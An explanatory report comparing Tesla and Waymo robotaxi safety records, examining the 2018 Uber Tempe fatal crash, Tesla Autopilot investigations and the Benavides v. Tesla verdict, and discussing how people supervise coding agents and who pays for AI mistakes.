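In late October, Musk wrote that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". Tesla's cars had driven 438,000 miles in Austin in one week without a safety monitor, compared with a weekly average of 406,000 for Waymo. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, noted that the Waymo figure was for April to June, because the company publishes its mileage about three months late. Across all cities, Waymo's weekly average that spring was about seven times Tesla's best week. But Tesla drove more miles in that week than in its first six months without monitors. The table adds Tesla's totals from its own safety report, as relayed in Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*, and its camera count from Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*.

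| | Waymo | Tesla | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Eight cameras (Cybercab) | Waymo, Asterisk |
| High-definition maps | Yes | No | Waymo, CEO Interviews |
| Driverless miles in total | 271.3 million (to June 2026) | 3.1 million (to 18 Oct 2026) | Waymo, Tesla Mag |
| Driverless miles per week | 3.90 million (average, Apr–Jun 2026) | 558,000 (best week by late Oct 2026) | Lambert |
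| City with most driverless miles | Phoenix, 92.1 million | Austin, 2.1 million | Waymo, Tesla Mag |

Tesla's crash record is harder to interpret. By mid-January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes involving its Austin robotaxis, or one every 57,000 miles, over about 800,000 miles, nearly all driven with an employee aboard. Fortune (2026) called this four to eight times worse than human driving, depending on the measure. That comparison is unfair to Tesla, because its reports include slight contact that human drivers seldom report. If the share of crashes serious enough to call the police was the same as in the study by Teoh and colleagues, about three of the 14 would count, which is close to the human rate in the cities they studied.

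By November Tesla's robotaxis had 43 crash reports, up from 22 in July. The median speed just before the crash was 1 mph, according to *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article AutoGuide says it wrote using AI. The federal filings also show eight Cybercab crashes, as does Loynds (2026), *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Four of them are among the 43 reports and happened in the Austin robotaxi service at 5 mph or less. In one, a Cybercab with a passenger drove over a raised concrete edge, crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb. The other four, which NHTSA lists separately as driver-assistance crashes, involved test cars with a person at a steering wheel. They include a 53 mph collision in Philadelphia and two crashes that caused minor injuries. Tesla redacted its written accounts of all four as confidential business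 information, so outsiders can't tell whether the software, the test driver or someone else was at fault.

In its safety report, Tesla counts no injuries in 3.1 million miles and estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. It counts an injury only if the robotaxi made first contact, which excludes a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and somebody went to hospital. The count also omits a case listed in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, in which a Dallas passenger claimed to have sought medical care after a robotaxi hit a pothole at about 29 mph in September. Tesla may have left this case out because it doesn't treat hitting a pothole as a collision.

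By Tesla's figures, average drivers would have had nine injury cases, so having only two would still be very unlikely to be luck. At the lower rate that Teoh and colleagues calculated for San Francisco, average drivers would have had about four, and would have two or fewer by chance about a quarter of the time. Tesla's cars may well be safer than average drivers on the slow streets where they run, but the evidence for this is far weaker than it is for Waymo's cars.

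Tesla's remote staff also sometimes drive the car, which Waymo's don't. In five of Tesla's crash reports, a remote operator had taken control before the crash, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. The operators hit a metal fence at 8 mph, a construction barrier at 9 mph, a tree stump, a dumpster and a parked SUV. Waymo's nearest equivalent is a tool for moving a blocked vehicle at up to 2 mph, which the company told Senator Markey it had used only in training. Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the five crashes cast doubt on Tesla's claim to Level 4. Occasional remote driving at less than 10 mph doesn't settle whether that claim is true, but Tesla doesn't publish how often it happens. Crash reports roughly doubled between July and November while unsupervised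 miles rose about eightfold, which is evidence against Motorhead's other claim, that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles. The comparison is inexact, though, because the reports include cars with monitors aboard, whose miles Tesla leaves out.

If a single network could drive anywhere, Tesla should need little work to open a new city. It added five cities between January, when it removed the monitors in Austin, and mid-October, a faster pace than Waymo's in its early years. But its three Florida cities together had logged only about 160,000 miles by then, 5% of the total. Tesla still sets a geofence in each city, and it had been testing in Phoenix and Las Vegas for months without opening there.

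Waymo has been expanding faster. It opened San Diego to invited riders in September and to everyone on 14 October. Two weeks later, it said it would open nearly 250 square miles of new territory across five cities within a week. Maps and lidar don't prevent rapid growth, though they may make each car and each new city more expensive.

### Whether the larger fleet will win

Karpathy made the best-known case for Tesla's approach in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that Waymo got an early start because it could pack so many sensors into a car, but that Tesla's strategy was "more scalable" and that driving at scale would "look a lot more like that". He also thought that Waymo's service was not yet economical and that its remote staff did more than riders realised, though he admitted that he didn't know the specifics of its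 system. Waymo's fleet has grown a great deal since then, but that doesn't prove that the service makes money. The five crashes suggest that his concern about remote staff applies at least as much to Tesla.

The number of cars is the strongest part of his case. If each of Tesla's 1.74 million subscribers drove 12,000 miles a year and used the supervised system for a third of those miles, they would cover about 7 billion miles a year with it. Waymo's cars drive about 200 million miles a year at their spring pace. An event that happens once in a billion miles would occur about seven times a year in Tesla's fleet and once every five years in Waymo's. If Tesla can find the clips of those seven events and learn the right response from them, it will have real examples of situations that Waymo has to simulate.

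That condition is very uncertain, because Tesla has to find the seven clips in billions of miles of driving, often without a crash to mark them. And when a supervising driver brakes for a wobbling cyclist, nobody learns what the software would have done. Waymo makes this argument in its list of lessons, where it calls the idea of improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver "a false summit". Waymo has a stake in the argument because it took the other route, but Tesla's own caution supports it. After years of supervised driving, Tesla still relies on geofences, local testing and remote operators. The federal investigation of the supervised system raises a separate doubt about whether drivers correct it reliably enough for their corrections to teach it much.

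More data also doesn't prove that a car is safe. By the method Kalra and Paddock used for deaths, Tesla would need to drive about 13 million miles without a serious injury to show that its cars cause no more serious injuries than average drivers do. By mid-October, its cars had driven 3.1 million miles with no monitor aboard. At the pace of its best week, Tesla would reach 13 million around February 2027. Most of those miles would be on slow streets in Texas, so it would then have to start a new count for freeways.

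## Uber's fatal crash in Tempe: why human supervisors miss failures

Tesla can learn from its customers' corrections only if drivers notice when the software goes wrong. In the best-documented case of a supervisor noticing too late, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018. The car, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, hit her at 39 mph. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), Herzberg's was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle.

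### What the car detected

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her until the car hit her. The timeline below comes from the federal accident report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Safety driver |
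|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way | Looking down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | Looking down |
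| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the system recognises an emergency but holds off braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alert sounds and the system plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
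| 0.02 | | | Turns the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate her speed and treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Until the last second and a half, both predictions put her outside the car's path. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed the system to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only after tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian.

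The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but didn't brake immediately, because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the software waited one second to check the hazard and give the safety driver a chance to take over. It didn't alert the driver when that second began. Afterwards, it braked firmly only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

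Immediate braking would probably have made this crash much less severe. By a rough calculation from the board's data, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph when the one-second delay began. At the braking rate that Tempe police measured on that road, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop. Brakes take a fraction of a second to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at about 20 mph.

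The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the test system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors, but an outside laboratory that repeated the crash on a track with a dummy also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed a great deal.

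### The safety driver and the missing second operator

With the Volvo's automatic emergency braking disabled, the safety driver, Vasquez, was the last protection against a collision. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had Herzberg in normal view for 3.9 seconds after the road straightened, and could have stopped in time by braking fully within the first 1.9 seconds. Vasquez was looking towards the bottom of the centre console for most of that time.

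The safety driver had been looking down repeatedly all evening, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. Streaming service records show that a television programme played on her account throughout the trip.

She first told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but it had recorded no input. Her lawyers later told the court that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, NHPR reported. The car's camera didn't capture the bottom of the console, so the records don't show what she was reading or watching, but on either account she wasn't watching the road.

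Uber had made it harder for anyone to catch this. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that the second person had also been an extra pair of eyes and a reminder to the driver to do her job.

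Uber could have noticed Vasquez's habit from the camera that filmed each driver, but its managers rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at recordings of her. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

### The board's findings and the criminal case

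The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. When the crash happened, the test unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no manager whose only job was safety.

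The board also criticised Arizona. The state required companies testing without anyone in the car to submit a statement about safety and insurance, but required nothing from companies that kept a person inside. It therefore treated a safety driver as sufficient protection without asking how the company would keep that person attentive. The board listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as a contributing factor too, and tests found a level of methamphetamine in her blood that strongly suggested impairment.

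Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had left her without a colleague, and said a crash was "not a question of if but when". The board's findings support much of that argument, although its reports don't assign legal blame.

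Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it put two people in each car and added a camera system that sounded a chime whenever the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. It later agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, Urmson's start-up.

### Why attention fades

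Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, had described the problem 35 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. She wrote that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the parts that the designers couldn't automate, including taking over when the system fails. Drawing on earlier studies of attention, she argued that even a motivated person can't keep paying attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens.

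She also argued that skills fade without practice. An operator who takes over only in emergencies gets little practice, yet faces the hardest situations. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most investment in operator training. Fading skills probably didn't matter much in Tempe, where the driver only had to brake, but they could matter for someone who has used driver assistance for years and suddenly has to control a skidding car.

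In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how an automatic system's reliability affects the attention of the people supervising it. Volunteers performed two tasks of a simulated flight by hand while the system watched the gauges, and they had to spot any fault it missed. They caught about four in five of its failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about a third when it stayed constant. In a second experiment, volunteers who had only the gauges to watch did well, which suggests that complacency grows when other tasks compete for attention. Uber gave the remaining operator such a task when it removed the second one.

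Looking at the road isn't enough either. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues published test-track experiments in which people supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a parked car or a rubbish bag that the automation wouldn't avoid. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 crashed while looking straight at the object, presumably because they expected the car to avoid it. A camera that checks where a driver is looking would not have detected a problem. The crash rate on real roads could be higher or lower, because the drives were short and the drivers knew they were on a test track.

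Google had reached a similar conclusion from a trial with its own staff. Around 2012 it lent employees cars that could steer themselves on freeways, made them promise to watch the road, and filmed them. Some used their phones or put on make-up, and one fell asleep. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, told Reuters in 2017 that the company then gave up on driver assistance and decided to build only cars that needed no human driver. The videos weren't a controlled study, and the decision also suited a company that didn't sell cars. But it changed the human role, so that Waymo's remote assistance staff don't have to watch a car for hours.

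### Tesla's Autopilot and supervised Full Self-Driving

Tesla gives ordinary owners the same job Vasquez had, without her three weeks of training. Its older driver-assistance system, Autopilot, combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles. When the agency closed the case in April 2024, it had found 467 crashes, with 54 injuries and 14 deaths, according to Fortune (2024).

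The most useful evidence comes from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which measured how long drivers had to react in 109 crashes where the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. An attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19. In 135 incidents with braking data, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention, which at the time relied heavily on slight pressure on the steering wheel.

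These figures show how supervision fails but not how often. NHTSA looked only at crashes, so it didn't count the times a driver corrected the car. It also couldn't calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police.

Tesla's design contributed to the problem. NHTSA called the company an outlier because its system would operate in many situations but had weak checks on the driver. Adjusting the steering by hand switched off automatic steering completely, whereas rival systems paused and then resumed. This penalised drivers for staying involved. Courts have also had to divide responsibility in such cases, as a Florida jury did in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

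Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot in December 2023 and sent out a software update. The update enlarged the warnings, checked drivers' attention more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and suspended their access for a week if they repeatedly ignored warnings.

The evidence that this worked is weak. In May 2024, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* listed 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. When the agency's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. One of the changes, a simpler way to turn Autopilot on and off, was optional, and drivers could disable it while driving. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune he found it hard to believe that much analysis showed the changes would improve safety.

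Twenty crashes in under five months is about four a month, compared with roughly 17 a month of the same types in the year to August 2023. But the later count was preliminary and covered only cars that had installed the update, and it is impossible to tell whether the crash rate fell without knowing how many miles those cars drove. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would allow a much better comparison.

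The agency is now examining Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for a related problem. The system relies only on cameras, and NHTSA wants to know whether it warns the driver when glare, dust or fog impairs the cameras' view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes reviewed, the system gave no warning or warned only immediately before impact. It had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

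On 18 March 2026, eight years to the day after Herzberg's death, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. Tesla told investigators that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In July, NHTSA asked for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

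Nine crashes are very few for a system that drives billions of miles a year, though NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The timing of the alerts matters more than the number of crashes, because a driver who relied on the car to signal when it needed help would have been alerted too late to act, much as Vasquez was 0.2 seconds before her car hit Herzberg.

### Approving what a software agent does

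People who use software agents also supervise a system that usually works. By default, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks the user to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users can let it act without asking, and Anthropic has measured how many do.

New users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share was over 40% among users with about 750 sessions, Blockchain News reported. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic found that the time agents spent working on their own rose smoothly across model releases, and concluded that users were gradually trusting agents more.

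That conclusion is plausible, but the data allow other explanations. Anthropic cautions that part of the rise may come from users changing a default that never suited them (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reprinted by The Greek Courier, 2026). People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users, and may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start. The figures probably understate how many actions nobody reads beforehand, because a user who clicks "approve" without reading still counts as approving by hand.

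Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This doesn't necessarily mean they were paying closer attention. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while a user who has switched approvals off has to interrupt. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. Unlike NHTSA's crash data on drivers, the interruption rate doesn't reveal how many mistakes people missed.

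People are likely to do badly at approving every action, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions found that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Hardly anyone could read every command carefully for that long, particularly when nearly all of them are fine.

A software developer can review an AI agent's work afterwards, which a safety driver can't do with a car's driving. Vasquez had about four seconds to see Herzberg and brake. A developer can let an agent work for an hour, then read the changes, run tests, ask a colleague to check them, and restore the previous version if something is wrong. She doesn't have to stay alert while nothing happens, and she can do the review when she is rested. This makes unattended work much less dangerous in software than on the road, provided that the errors are reversible and somebody does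 the review.

Rare failures are also easy to miss when people review work afterwards. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, even though they could take as long as they liked. A developer who has found nothing wrong in fifty sets of changes may likewise read the next one too quickly.

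Later review also doesn't help with actions that take effect at once and can't be undone, such as emailing a customer or deleting the only copy of a file. Somebody has to check these beforehand, and the tool can make that easier by asking only about risky actions. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, of which two could do lasting harm, and one of those two is a mistake. The mistake would be in one of 200 prompts if the tool asked about every action, but in one of two if it asked only about the risky ones. If people missed mistakes at the rates that Wolfe and his colleagues found, the chance of missing this one would fall from at least 30% to about 7%. Reading commands differs from searching images, so the real figures would differ, and the tool would first have to identify the two risky actions correctly.

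## Benavides v. Tesla: who pays when automation fails

The maker of an automated system can be ordered to pay damages even when the person using it failed to supervise it. In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a crash whose driver had admitted that he wasn't watching the road. It was the first federal jury verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The case is now on appeal.

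### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S from his office to his home in Key Largo, Florida, about 100 miles away. He had Autopilot on and was on the phone with an airline, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. The rest of this account comes from the pre-trial ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

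Card Sound Road is a two-lane rural road, mostly unlit, with a stop sign at a T-junction. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. The automatic steering stayed on, and the dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would no longer brake. The car crashed about 66 seconds later.

In that time he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected the stop sign, the painted stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and didn't brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, for no recorded reason. The Tesla ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

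"Oh my God, I wasn't looking," McGee told the emergency operator. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at that speed, and that noticing stop signs was his job, not the car's.

Tesla had a record of how McGee used Autopilot. When a driver ignored enough warnings, the system counted a "strikeout" and locked him out, but he could clear it by stopping, shifting into park and setting off again. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. On the drive that ended in the crash, he already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

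### The case against Tesla's design

The plaintiffs, Benavides's family and Angulo, argued that the car had three design defects: it let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system wasn't designed for, its checks on the driver's attention were too weak, and it didn't brake for hazards outside its lane. They also said Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. A Florida jury can find a design defective if the car is less safe than an ordinary buyer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and leaving it out made the car unsafe. Either way, the jury has to judge the car by the technology of the year it was made.

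Tesla's own manual supported the first complaint. In it, Tesla told owners to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could turn it on almost anywhere. A geofence would have prevented that. Tesla answered that in a Level 2 car the driver decides when the system is appropriate.

Cause was harder to prove. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that a geofence wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating, that he could have dropped his phone in any car, and that people run that stop sign without Autopilot. One expert, the robotics professor Mary Cummings, thought he had reached for the phone because he trusted the car to handle the driving while he did, but she had no study showing that Tesla's wording confused drivers.

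The argument about McGee's attention was stronger. Cummings said that Tesla's later recall, which suspends drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings, would probably have kept him off Autopilot that day. His 23 strikeouts in three months make that easy to believe. Tesla objected in its August 2025 post-trial motion that no car on sale in 2019 had all the features the experts wanted or could have avoided the crash at McGee's speed (Tesla (2025)).

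Marketing played a less direct part than news coverage suggested. A Tesla video said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and two days before the crash Musk predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. But nobody showed that McGee had seen the video, and he said Musk's claims hadn't influenced his purchase. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claim that Tesla had misrepresented the car. She let the design and warning claims go to trial partly because McGee had expected Autopilot to avoid a collision, so his admission didn't automatically make him solely responsible (Stempel 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

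The victims' position also mattered, because Benavides and Angulo had never agreed to supervise Autopilot. Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The plaintiff in that case was the driver, who had been drinking.

### How the jury reached $243 million

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides's parents (Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, 2025). The jury put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed $42.57 million of the $129 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum.

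The other $200 million was punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Florida allows them against a manufacturer only on clear and convincing evidence of a disregard for life as serious as in manslaughter. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the jury that Tesla was worth about $77 billion, or roughly $33.7 million for each day since the crash. The jury didn't explain its reasons, but Cummings later told a Bloomberg podcast that she thought it was punishing Tesla for hiding the car's data, which an outside specialist had recovered. Tesla pointed out that the judge had found no bad faith in how it handled the data.

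Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, Fortune (2025) reported, and the verdict cost it four times as much.

### The appeal

In a decision made public on 20 February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

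The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of fault. Florida limits them to three times compensation, but the two sides disagree about which figure to triple. Tripling the full $129 million gives a limit of $387 million, which would leave the award intact, while tripling only Tesla's share gives about $128 million, which would reduce it. Tesla argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages further, to the amount of its share. It also argues that it should owe none at all, because a Florida appeals court threw out a claim for punitive damages in a similar case, *Tesla v. Banner*, in 2025. The table shows what Tesla would pay under each outcome, in millions of dollars.

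| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | 42.57 | 200 | 242.57 |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | 42.57 | 127.71 | 170.28 |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | 42.57 | 42.57 | 85.14 |
| As above, with the jury's $129 million cut to $69 million | About 23 | About 23 | About 46 |
| No punitive damages | 42.57 | 0 | 42.57 |
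| Judgment for Tesla | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel the judgment against Tesla or at least apply the cap, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The same day, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and an association of insurers argued in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that such liability is an "innovation tax" that would lead manufacturers to drop safety features. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

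Tesla's behaviour so far shows little sign of the tax. Since the verdict, the company has removed the monitors from its Texas robotaxis and started a service with cars that have no steering wheel. On 9 November 2026 it was still asking the court to vacate the judgment (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

### When no driver can share the blame

In Benavides, the jury assigned 67% of the blame to the driver, but a Level 4 car has no human driver. If a robotaxi ran the same stop sign and a jury valued the injuries the same way, the operator would owe the full $129 million in compensatory damages, about three times Tesla's share, plus any punitive damages.

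An operator can still blame other people on the road, usually with good reason, since Waymo was seldom the main contributor to the crashes the insurance institute's researchers examined. Some cases are less clear. Jenifer Hanki, a San Francisco cyclist, sued Waymo in 2025 after a passenger opened a car door into her path. The passenger's mistake caused the crash, but Hanki argued that Waymo's passenger warning system had failed.

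Companies tend to settle the worst cases. Uber reached an agreement with Elaine Herzberg's family less than two weeks after its test car killed her in Tempe. Fortune reported in 2024 that Cruise paid between $8 million and $12 million to a woman its robotaxi had dragged after a human driver knocked her into its path. Settlement terms are normally confidential, so outsiders know little about what a serious driverless crash costs.

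At Level 3, who pays depends on whether the person or the system was driving at the moment of the crash. Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, promised in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode, and Mercedes later took a similar position on Drive Pilot. In Germany, the car owner's insurer pays the victim first and can then pursue the manufacturer if the system was defective. German law also requires the car to record when control passes between person and system. A switch-off 1.65 seconds before impact, as in McGee's car, would be no defence for a Level 3 manufacturer that had promised the driver ten seconds' notice.

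Britain has written this division into law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every self-driving car to have an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, that answers to the regulator for how the car drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat, the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for offences such as dangerous driving or speeding. They must take over when prompted, and they remain responsible for things like insurance. If nobody in the car has that role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government said in 2025 that the full system would start in the second half of 2027.

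An older British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. It makes the car's insurer pay the victim when the car was driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured person therefore doesn't have to prove a software defect, which took the Benavides plaintiffs years of litigation. But the act applies only to cars that the government lists as self-driving, so a driver like McGee using a Level 2 system in Britain would count as an ordinary careless driver.

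### How insurers price automated driving

An insurer sets a premium mainly by multiplying how often it expects claims by how much it expects each to cost. For a Level 2 car, it still starts with the driver's age, record and address, because the driver is responsible. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would cut its per-mile price by about half while a Tesla's supervised driving system was on. It was betting that the driver and the software together crash much less often than the driver alone.

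For a robotaxi, the fleet's record replaces the driver's. In 2024, researchers at Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 26 injury claims and 78 property damage claims, but it had two and nine. Claims are a useful measure because an insurer normally pays one only when its customer is at least partly responsible. But two injury claims are too few to estimate cost well, and they take years to settle.

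Insurance can also be expensive when claims are rare, if a single claim can be enormous. At its spring pace, Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year. If it owed $129 million in compensation once a decade, that would add about 6.5 cents to the cost of every mile. An American who pays $1,800 a year for insurance and drives 12,000 miles pays 15 cents a mile for all coverage. Punitive damages are worse for the company, because Florida and California don't let it insure against punitive damages for its own conduct.

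### Who pays for a software agent's mistake

The best-known case about a company's AI giving wrong information concerned the chatbot on Air Canada's website. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked it about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a normal ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, stated correctly on another page of the site, didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found the airline negligent and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

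A small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered questions. But the reasoning applies easily to a software agent that issues refunds or books flights, because a customer deals with the company and can't tell what software it uses. California has barred a related defence by statute since 1 January 2026, so a defendant that developed or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

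The company that sells the agent is much better protected. OpenAI's standard business terms have limited what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose an online shop pays $200 a month for an agent, and the agent mistakenly wipes the shop's order records, costing it $50,000. Under a cap like that, the shop could recover at most $2,400. Its customers could still claim from the shop for orders that never arrived.

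A contract's cap on liability binds only the parties who agreed to it. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday, a company whose software many employers use to screen candidates, for discrimination. In July 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense. She hasn't held Workday liable, but its contracts with employers don't stop applicants from suing it.

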